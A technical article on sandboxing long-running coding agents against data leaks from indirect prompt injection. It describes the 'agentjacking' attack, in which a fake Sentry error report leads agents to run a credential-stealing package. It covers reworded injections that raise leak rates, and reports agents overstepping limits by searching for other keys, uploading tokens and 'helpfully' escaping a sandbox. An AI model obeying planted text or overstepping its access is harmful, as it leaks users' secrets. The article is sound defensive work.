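# Sandboxing long-running coding agents against data leaks from indirect prompt injection

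## How a hidden instruction makes a coding agent leak data

A coding agent is a large language model that works in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code, running commands and fetching web pages. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test, and the agent carries it out on its own, which can take from a few seconds to several days. The agent normally has the developer's permissions on the machine, so it can open the same private files and use the same passwords and keys.

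A coding agent reads a lot of text written by people the developer doesn't know, including documentation, bug reports, web pages and the code of third-party software packages. Anyone who can add to that text can plant an instruction in it, and the agent may follow the instruction as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. If the instruction is to collect private data and send it to someone with no right to it, and the agent obeys, the result is called exfiltration.

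One defence is a sandbox, a boundary outside the model that restricts which files, processes and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. It is hard to decide how strict the sandbox should be, because most restrictions also interfere with work the developer wants done.

### The agent loop

The language model only produces text, and a surrounding program called the harness turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's Codex, and other coding agents work similarly. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note of the current folder, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends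 the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single task.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSHIELD*, a paper on security instructions for coding agents, put the loop into two equations:

$$a_i = M(P \oplus h_{<i}), \qquad o_i = \mathcal{T}(a_i)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $P$ is the operator's standing instructions, $h_{<i}$ is everything that happened before step $i$, and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. The model produces an action $a_i$ from the joined text. The tools $\mathcal{T}$ carry it out, and the result $o_i$ becomes part of the history for the next step. So if the agent opens a stranger's web page at step 12, that stranger's words are part of the model's input for every action from step 13 onward.

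When the conversation history nears the limit of the model's context window, Codex replaces it with a smaller set of items that represents the conversation so far. This may drop a planted instruction, or it may keep a condensed version without the surrounding page that would have shown where the instruction came from.

Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes long-running execution as a process that lasts hours or days, with perhaps thousands of model calls. More calls generally mean more outside text in the history and more chances for the agent to act on it. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes agents that stay coherent for longer and recover from errors without losing track of the task. Users want this persistence, but an agent following an attacker's instructions can use it to get around a first failure.

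Developers supervise agents less closely as runs get longer. A developer at the keyboard might notice an odd command, but nobody is watching overnight, and a leak can take only seconds. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default in most Claude Code plans, so that a separate model approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* lists longer stretches of autonomous work among the benefits.

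### Direct and indirect injection

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses the term only for cases where trusted and untrusted text share one prompt, and calls it jailbreaking when someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing. The distinction matters because developers who think prompt injection means jailbreaking tend to see it as the model vendor's embarrassment and ignore it.

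An attacker delivers a direct injection through the channel where the user types, and an indirect injection inside content that the agent fetches while working.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could steer someone else's AI system by leaving instructions where the system was likely to look. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they built for the purpose. Web page text that was invisible to human visitors still changed how Bing Chat behaved. For code tools, they identified code imported from public repositories as a place to plant instructions. They argued more generally that having a model process retrieved outside text is comparable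 to running a stranger's program.

Direct injection can also cause a leak. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it. Most of the prompt read like routine set-up work, but one step told Claude Code to read the file that holds the user's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences inside the model look for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had pasted in the instruction. The company concluded that only limits outside the model could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

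A language model can't simply treat fetched text as information because it has no separate channels for instructions and data. Databases solved a similar problem by letting a program send a command separately from the values to fill in, so that the database will not run a value as a command. In a language model, as Willison describes it, everything ends up "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes.

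In Codex, for example, Bolin explains that the harness labels each message in the initial prompt with a role, such as system, developer or user, to indicate how much weight the model should give it. But a label works only to the extent that the model has learned to respect it, because it influences the model's next prediction but can't prevent any particular output.

Engineers can try to detect injection attempts, train models to rank instructions above data, or mark for the model which part is data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's warning that, for this reason, there may never be a complete fix of the kind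 that exists for SQL injection. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The model holds authority on someone's behalf, and an outsider without that authority can trick the model into using it. It is therefore sensible to assume that the agent will sometimes be fooled, and to decide beforehand how much authority it should have when that happens.

### Three conditions for a leak

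Willison argues that an agent following a hidden instruction can leak private data only if three conditions are met: it has access to that data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of them completely prevents the theft, although a fooled agent could still do other damage, such as deleting files.

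Ordinary coding work supplies all of them. The private data includes the source code and usually more. Wu and colleagues note that coding agents now operate in development environments that contain credentials. At a company that holds patient records, the environment may also contain a copy of real records that somebody loaded for testing.

Nearly every task brings in untrusted content. The agent reads a bug report to learn what is broken, then the documentation of the package that seems to be at fault, then perhaps a web page where someone had the same error. Checking the tools is not enough, because a safe tool can still return text that contains malicious instructions. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file into the prompt.

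Data can leave through routine development work, such as installing packages, fetching pages, pushing code to shared repositories and calling online services. Willison argues that any tool that can make a web request can also send data out, even if the request only loads an image.

Sometimes a single tool is enough to leak data. Willison describes a flaw in GitHub's MCP server. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. GitHub's server could read both private repositories and public issues, which an attacker could file. It could also open pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

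He advises users to avoid the combination entirely. That is hard to follow fully with a coding agent, which needs to see the company's code to repair it and outside text to look things up. A company can instead narrow each condition, for instance by letting the agent see the source code but no cloud keys, or by letting it reach the company's own package store and nothing else on the internet.

### Agentjacking, from fake error to stolen keys

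In June 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, published a case in which all three conditions were present during a routine task. The company calls the attack "agentjacking" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026).

The attack uses Sentry, a monitoring service popular with developers. When a website or app crashes, its code sends Sentry an error report, which the developers review later. Sending a report requires a key. For websites, this key is public because it is in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Sentry documents this as safe because the key lets its holder submit reports but not read them. However, this also lets strangers submit reports.

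The attacker sends Sentry a false crash report that imitates Sentry's own advice on resolving errors and includes a command. Nothing more happens until a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry errors, which is a normal request. The agent then fetches the fake error along with the real ones through Sentry's MCP server. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the agent cannot tell a real crash from an invented one. It runs the command, which starts an attacker-controlled software package with the developer's full privileges.

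According to Tenet Security, that package can access environment variables, which are settings available to running programs and often hold keys for Amazon's cloud and for GitHub. It can also access credentials for the version-control system Git, the addresses of private repositories and the developer's identity. It can silently send all of this to the attacker's server. A cloud key may give the attacker access to much more than one laptop, and at a company with patient records it might open the database.

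The Next Web's *Agentjacking* points out that every step in this chain is authorised, since the developer is allowed to use Sentry and the agent is allowed to read from it and run commands. Firewalls and intrusion-detection software on company computers therefore had nothing to flag. The agents ran the code even when their prompts instructed them to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would let a stranger submit a fake error report, though some of them may have no coding agent that reads Sentry. Better evidence that the attack works outside a laboratory comes from SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, which reports that AI assistants ran Tenet's test code at more than 100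 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm. Tenet has a commercial interest in the subject, but so many executions on real systems are hard to dismiss.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to The Next Web, Sentry accepted that the problem was real but would not attempt a fundamental fix, which it described as "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter for one specific string of text. A fix is difficult because Sentry's service has to accept error messages from programs it does not control, and those messages can contain anything. Even if Sentry found a perfect filter, the same weakness would remain in support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation.

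### Three places to act

A defender can intervene at the model, at the sandbox or at the approval step.

- **The model.** Its maker can train it to disregard orders that turn up in fetched text, and the company using it can add warnings or scan tool results before the model reads them. These measures make obedience to a planted instruction less likely, in some recent tests much less likely, but they leave some chance of it.
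- **The sandbox.** The operating system or a virtual machine refuses to open a file or a connection, whatever the model has decided to do. The refusal does not depend on how persuasive the planted text was, only on whether the rules are right and the software that enforces them works.
- **The approval step.** Before certain actions run, a person answers a permission prompt or an automatic reviewer decides. A reviewer can weigh things that a fixed rule cannot, such as whether the user really asked for this upload, and can also get them wrong.

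Anthropic uses a slightly different breakdown that treats external content as a separate area to defend, for example by letting a connector read a database but not write to it.

In the agentjacking case, the model was the layer that failed, and the added warning did not prevent the failure. Discussing a separate database incident in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) makes the general point that the possible damage depends on what an agent can do, and that a warning in the prompt does not remove any of those abilities.

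Even in a sandbox, the agent would have fetched the fake error, believed it, and tried to run the command. But if the sandbox had held no cloud keys or GitHub tokens, either in files or in environment variables, the attacker's package would have found little besides the project folder. Exposing that folder would still do harm if the code is secret, and the package could also have tampered with the code.

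Egress control, meaning rules on outgoing network traffic, could have blocked the attack at two points. If the rules had refused every destination by default, the package could not have been downloaded. But many companies have to allow downloads from a public package registry because their builds depend on it, so the package might well have been downloaded and run. It would then have tried to contact the attacker's server, and the connection would have failed because that address would not have been on the list of permitted destinations.

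The Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Such a sandbox would have applied to the agentjacking command, but not to an injection that told the agent to send data out through a connected MCP tool.

The approval step is the least certain of the three here. A person who had just asked for the Sentry errors to be fixed would have seen a request to run a package that looked like Sentry's own fix, and might easily have agreed. An automatic reviewer has a similar problem. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he describes a hypothetical malicious package whose instructions present a second malicious package as a normal step before running the tests, and says he cannot see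 how any version of the reviewer would catch it. The command looks like many legitimate ones, and the harm is in code that the reviewer has not read. Willison's response is to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also take dangerous actions without an attacker's influence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, understanding the goal but going further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. An injection may have redirected it. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see.

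Some of the overeager cases in Anthropic's internal log look like theft, although no attacker had instructed the agents, which were trying to finish their tasks. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In another example, adapted from the same log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables for other keys it could use. A third prepared to post a script on a public GitHub page to share it for debugging.

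Investigators need to know whether an injection or an overeager agent caused a leak. If it was an injection, they have to find and remove the planted text, which other agents may also have read. An overeager agent acts on a task description that gave it too much freedom, so a scanner looking for hostile text would have found nothing. It usually sends the data to a familiar service, quite possibly one that the company permits, whereas an attacker picks the destination and can change tactics when one route fails. Willison treats accidental damage and injection as separate problems and worries more about injection.

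However, the limits work regardless of the cause. Anthropic says of its reviewer that blocking the action is the defence in all four cases, and the same is true of a file boundary or a network rule. It has to be a real boundary, because a capable agent may test it without malice. Anthropic has seen its own models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. If the boundary holds and the credentials were never inside it, an agent that looks for other credentials after a login error will find none, and neither will the package from the fake Sentry report.

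## Estimating how often an agent will follow a hidden instruction

A company deciding how tightly to confine a coding agent needs to know how often the model will obey a planted instruction when nothing outside the model intervenes. AI developers publish estimates in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Published rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, range from 0.07% to 57%. The rates vary partly with the setting and the number of tries, but the attacker's skill matters most.

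Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model's system card, which has a section on prompt injection. A company using the newer model should start with that section.

### Replaying known attacks

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people try to trick AI agents with planted text. It used the submissions to build the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, working with several model developers and with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use (operating a desktop through its screen). In each one, the attacker uses planted text to try to make the agent cause irreversible harm, such as by sending out private data or making a payment. Gray Swan keeps the attacks that worked on several models and replays them against new ones, so the attacks aren't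 adapted to the model being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Claude models had no additional safeguards, while the other developers' models ran in their public versions, which may have included their own protections.

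By September Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts Opus 5 at 4.8% within 15 attempts on the new version, more than double the July figure. The set-up had also changed a little, because Anthropic now let its misuse filters pass some requests to an older model. Fable 5.1 had lower rates of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. Its rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Of the three, tool use is the closest to an agent working through connectors. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most other developers' models were between 24% and 53%.

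Anthropic leaves out models that contestants had targeted in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rate for a model then excludes attacks written specifically for it, which are the kind a determined attacker would write.

Figures for the newest OpenAI and Google models are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. The 2.87% failure rate can be compared with Gray Swan's numbers only if the two tests match in attempts, attackers and safeguards.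 For Gemini 4, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the Carbon version during long office tasks, and PromptArmor says no other benchmark is known to have achieved this. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to find such weaknesses, but it is easy to believe that some attacks work.

### Attackers that learn

Anthropic warns that a fixed list of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new model, with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. Shade has therefore practised on the scenarios but not on the model being tested.

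Anthropic ran most of these tests with and without two safeguards, injection probes and auto mode. Injection probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with automatic review. The rates below are Anthropic's, measured with extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
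|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and computer use | Fixed attacks from competitions | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Same | Same | 15 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding | Shade, older version | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%; 2.05% with probes | 2.68%; 0.39% with probes |
| Coding | Shade, stronger version | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%; 12.80% with probes | 90.93%; 18.21% with probes |
| Computer use | Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 0.07% with probes | 0.18%; 0.18% with probes |
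| Browser | Fixed attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%; 0% with auto mode | 2.09%; 0% with auto mode |

In the Shade and browser rows, the percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

The two coding rows matter most here. Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and Opus 5's rate on the same 40 scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93% with no change to the model. Opus 5 had looked very robust in July because the best available attacker was not yet good enough, and any low rate in a system card may have the same explanation. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February.

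No setting or model was safest on every test. On the fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 was weakest in computer use and strong in coding, while the reverse was true against Shade. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, did worse than Opus 5 on the July benchmark but far better against both versions of Shade when neither model had probes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

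The Fable 5.1 figures partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because one of Anthropic's misuse filters can hand it requests that look like hacking. In the older Shade test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. With the stronger Shade, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the filter may have diverted the attacks that were most likely to work. An engineer who picks a model for its robustness should find out which other models may answer in its place.

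Anthropic calls the stronger Shade's threat model "highly permissive", since real attackers seldom know the target's set-up and repeated failures may expose them. But an attacker can subscribe to the same coding agent and rehearse privately on a public code repository, though they would still have to guess the company's internal instructions and tools. So the risk to a company probably lies between that of the fixed attacks and that of the stronger Shade, and closer to the stronger Shade if the company uses a popular agent with default settings.

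### One attempt and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

because $(1-p)$ is the chance that one attempt fails and all $n$ have to fail for the agent to stay safe. A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but by this formula it becomes 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

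We can check the formula against published results. Anthropic has reported an attack success rate of about 0.1% for one attempt on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 to 6% after 100. VentureBeat gives 17.8% for one attempt on Opus 4.6 in computer use and 78.6% by the 200th, without safeguards. The remaining rows come from the system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. In the Shade rows, $p$ is the average over all attempts, and the last column gives the share of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once.

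| Test | $p$ | $n$ | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, Shade in coding (July) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1, older Shade in coding | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 77.5% (31 of 40) |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

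The formula's predictions are too high in every row. Rounding could explain the error in the first row, since a reported 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which gives predictions from 4.9% to 13.9%. In the second row, even the lowest possible prediction, 2.2%, is slightly too high, and rounding falls far short of explaining the errors in the other rows.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose the agent always obeys a planted instruction in one scenario out of 100 and never obeys it in the other 99. The average rate for a single attempt is 1%, so the formula predicts 63% after 100 attempts. The true figure is still 1%, because repeating the attempt doesn't change the outcome in any scenario. More generally, if scenario $i$ has rate $p_i$, the correct figure after $n$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^n$ over all the scenarios. This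 is never higher than the figure the formula gives for the average rate, and it falls further below that figure the more the scenarios differ.

When successes are very rare, the formula works well for the first few attempts. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs of the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, or 0.07%. At that rate, the formula predicts a 1.05% chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, and Anthropic reports 1.0%.

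For a defender, the formula gives a rough upper limit on what an attacker gains by repeating similar attempts. It offers a company limited reassurance, because it describes the average of 40 scenarios and the company's own set-up may differ from that average. Against the older Shade, Fable 5.1 resisted all 200 attempts in nine scenarios and failed at least once in the other 31, and a company cannot easily tell which group its set-up resembles.

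Dependence between attempts also matters when many agents read the same text. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If a thousand copies of one model read it, their responses won't be independent, because wording that fools one copy will probably fool many of the others. A company running many agents should expect leaks to come in clusters, separated by long quiet periods that are weak evidence of how the agents will respond to the next planted page.

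The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who changes the text after each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

### Rewording the same request

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how much the wording of a planted instruction affects whether an agent leaks data, keeping the requested leak the same. They gave an agent a made-up secret, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted address, and the task of summarising a web page. The agent made a single decision, either to send data or to finish. Its tools only recorded what it tried to do, so no data could escape. Every trial paired a clean page with a poisoned one, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret after the clean page and leaked it after the poisoned one.

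The researchers first tested GPT-4o on ten kinds of openly worded injection, and it leaked data in none of 200 trials. They then tried eight pages. One was plain, and the other seven made the leak look like a routine part of the task or the destination look like a trusted one. GPT-4o's leak rate rose to 40% across the eight pages, and two of the wordings worked every time.

Four of the other five models moved in the same direction. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 went from 10% to 62.5%, Llama 3.1 from 19.5% to 62.5%, and Gemma 2 from 22% to 86.2%. Mistral 7B hardly changed, from 26% to 27.5%. These percentages depend heavily on the wordings the researchers wrote, and they also vary by chance. GPT-4o leaked in 64 of 160 trials on one run and 51 of 160 on an identical one.

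All six models are old. Two are OpenAI models from 2024, and the other four are small open-weight models of about the same age. The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts with pages of this kind, although the researchers could not tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else was responsible. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Sol would behave. The pattern does seem to carry over, since Fable 5.1 also looked almost immune to a fixed list of coding attacks and then did badly against an attacker that had practised.

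Rahman and Kim also wrote five versions of one successful page and tested each ten times on GPT-4o. The average success rate was 52%, but individual versions ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who tried two versions would succeed 82% of the time, and one who tried three would succeed 96% of the time. The formula for independent attempts gives only 77% and 89%.

The reported figures would result if two of the five versions always worked, one worked in six trials out of ten, and two never worked. An attacker who picked one version at random and kept repeating it would then succeed at most 60% of the time, because two of the five never work. Switching to a new version after each failure soon finds one that works, so 15 different texts give an attacker a much better chance than 15 copies of the same text.

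Finding the first working page was much harder. The researchers wrote 13 pages built around new pretexts, and all 130 trials of those pages failed. Once a working page exists, though, variations on it are easy to make. A filter that blocks known attack text, such as the one Sentry added for a single string after the agentjacking report, stops the published version, but the attacker can still use that version as a template.

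### Why the model misses it

GPT-4o's confidentiality rule had almost no effect on whether it leaked the secret. When Rahman and Kim deleted the rule, the leak rate on the reworded pages went from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within ordinary variation between runs, and the openly worded attacks still failed every time. With or without the rule, GPT-4o ignored a stranger's demand for a secret but sometimes leaked it when doing so looked like a normal step of its task.

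This failure can usefully be called role confusion. Despite the harness's role labels, the model has to infer how much authority each piece of text carries, and it relies partly on the text's style. It can therefore give a passage from a web page the same authority as the task if the passage is written like a task specification. On this account, the model follows the hidden instruction because it fails to recognise that a prohibition applies, not because it weighs the prohibition and decides to ignore it.

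That would explain why defences based on wording gave such uneven results. When the researchers told GPT-4o not to transmit the secret "in any form" and listed specific forbidden behaviours, it leaked in none of 120 trials. When they kept the list but removed that phrase, it leaked in 48.8% of trials. They also tested SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to ignore commands in a separate channel for untrusted text. SecAlign resisted a standard injection in all 20 trials, while the ordinary model obeyed it in all 20. But SecAlign still leaked in 32.5% of trials with the reworded pages.

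A second model did better when it only had to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose a secret. It flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones. Its prompt described the behaviour it was looking for, so this result is close to a best case, but it suggests that a model can detect instructions in a separate check that it misses during a task. Anthropic's probes also check incoming text separately, and they cut the stronger Shade's success against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters.

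Two defences reduced the rate on the reworded pages to zero without having to recognise an attack. One allowed data to go only to approved destinations. The other split the agent into a planner that held the secret and a reader that saw the page, so neither had access to both. The split agent still produced a good summary in nine cases out of ten. These zeros follow from the design, and the tests covered only single decisions, so the results don't show how either defence would fare in a long coding task.

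### What to assume about the model

An engineer can reasonably assume that a current frontier model will ignore most planted instructions, particularly ones copied from earlier attacks. That resistance is useful, and so are the probes, though a company should check that they are running in the product it uses. But the published rates can't be turned into an annual risk of a leak. Suppose an agent meets planted text 20 times in a year. The Gray Swan coding result for Fable 5.1, roughly 0.02% per attempt, gives about a 0.4% chance of at least one success. The stronger Shade's rate with probes on, 12.80%, gives 94%. This calculation exaggerates the risk somewhat, but that hardly matters when two tests of the same product disagree by so much.

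For data whose leak would be serious, such as patient records, it is safer to set $p$ to 1. The engineer then assumes that a planted instruction has already succeeded, and works out what data the agent could read and where it could send it. A good score in last month's system card should not be used as an upper bound on $p$, because attackers may improve before the model does. This standard would be needlessly strict for a public code base with no credentials within the agent's reach.

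The model's own resistance to hidden instructions matters most where the sandbox has to let data out. An agent that must push code to a shared repository is permitted to send data there, and a rule based only on the destination cannot distinguish a normal commit from one containing a secret. The chance of a leak through that channel depends on the model and on whatever checks its actions before they run.

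## Limiting what the agent can read and change

If the agent follows a planted instruction, the damage depends on which files its commands can read and change. An engineer controls both by choosing a sandbox boundary and deciding what to put inside it. The contents usually matter more than the boundary, because even a virtual machine won't protect a cloud key copied into it.

### Choosing a boundary

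To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Boundaries differ mainly in what handles these requests and how much of the developer's machine is visible to the program.

A process sandbox runs the program on the developer's own system, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. On a Mac, the built-in Seatbelt framework does this according to a profile of permitted operations. On Linux, agents combine several tools. Bubblewrap starts a command in its own namespaces, which restrict its view of the machine's files and network. Seccomp filters the system calls a program may make, and Landlock lets a program give up access to parts of the file system. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex normally uses bubblewrap with seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback for less compatible systems. Claude Code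 also uses bubblewrap, and Anthropic offers an optional seccomp filter.

The kernel applies the same limits to every program that a sandboxed command starts. A check inside the harness covers only the command that the model proposed. If that command runs a build script that starts another program, the harness has no control over that program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the reason for enforcing limits in the operating system.

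A process sandbox is lightweight because there is no second system to build or start. Anthropic describes the overhead as minimal, although some file operations may be slightly slower. The main weakness is that sandboxed code still runs on the host's kernel, so a kernel bug could let it escape. Anthropic considers process sandboxes a large improvement for many individual developers and automated build jobs.

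A container also uses the host's kernel, but it starts from a separate set of files. The developer's home folder, with its SSH keys and cloud credentials, is absent unless somebody mounts it. The whole agent can run in the container, including parts that a command sandbox misses. However, somebody has to maintain the container image, and everything inside the container remains exposed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can send out anything the container holds, including Codex's login credentials.

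gVisor adds a layer between a container and the host's kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, in a program that runs outside the kernel. Malicious code would have to find a flaw in gVisor before it could attack the real kernel. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat product this way. The extra layer slows down system calls, so a build that opens thousands of small files suffers more than one that mostly calculates. Anthropic says the overhead is often worth it when several customers share the machines or when the agent processes untrusted content, as nearly every coding agent does.

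A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, leaves out most of the devices that an ordinary virtual machine emulates. This lets it start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds and add less than 5 MiB of memory to what the agent's programs need. The startup delay is negligible in a run that lasts hours, and NVIDIA notes that the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with that of the language model calls.

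A full virtual machine takes longer to start, and more can go wrong. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside one. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, so the agent could still answer the user and help find the fault. A full virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from a company's endpoint monitoring software.

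A virtual machine's security depends on the hypervisor, the emulated devices and whatever the host shares with it, so virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers got Claude Cowork to reach files on a Mac, and that Anthropic has partly mitigated the problem.

The last column of this table is a judgement about when each boundary is enough.

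| Boundary | What enforces it | Shared with the host | Cost | Enough when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel | The kernel and all files that the rules leave readable | Almost none | A developer is present and the rules hide credentials |
| Container | The host's kernel, through namespaces | The kernel and mounted folders | A short start and an image to maintain | The agent works unattended on code the company trusts |
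| gVisor | A program that handles system calls outside the kernel | Mounted folders and limited use of the kernel | Slower system calls | The agent runs unfamiliar code, or several teams share a server |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | Hardware and shared folders | Under 125 ms to start with Firecracker | The agent works unattended with unfamiliar code or sensitive data |
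| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | Hardware and shared folders | A full start-up and more memory | Policy demands a separate kernel, or the task needs a complete operating system |

For overnight work, a small virtual machine is a good default if the team can operate one. A developer who is watching the agent can reasonably use its built-in process sandbox after tightening the default read rules. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in command sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs, because it covers only shell commands.

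### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

The table below compares Claude Code's command sandbox, as Anthropic documented it in December 2026, with Codex's standard workspace-write mode, as OpenAI documented it in mid-2026. Hooks are commands the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as when the user submits a prompt.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on at installation | No | Yes |
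| Files that commands can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | The whole computer |
| Files that commands can write | The working folder, any folders the user adds, and a temporary folder | The workspace and temporary folders such as /tmp |
| Protected from writing inside the workspace | Claude Code's settings, hooks, skills and MCP configuration; shell start-up files; the editor folders .vscode and .idea; Git's hooks and configuration | The whole of .git, .agents and .codex |
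| Network | No hosts allowed at the start | Off |
| Built-in file tools | Outside the sandbox, under permission rules | Inside |
| MCP servers | Outside | Outside |
| Hooks | Outside | Assume outside |
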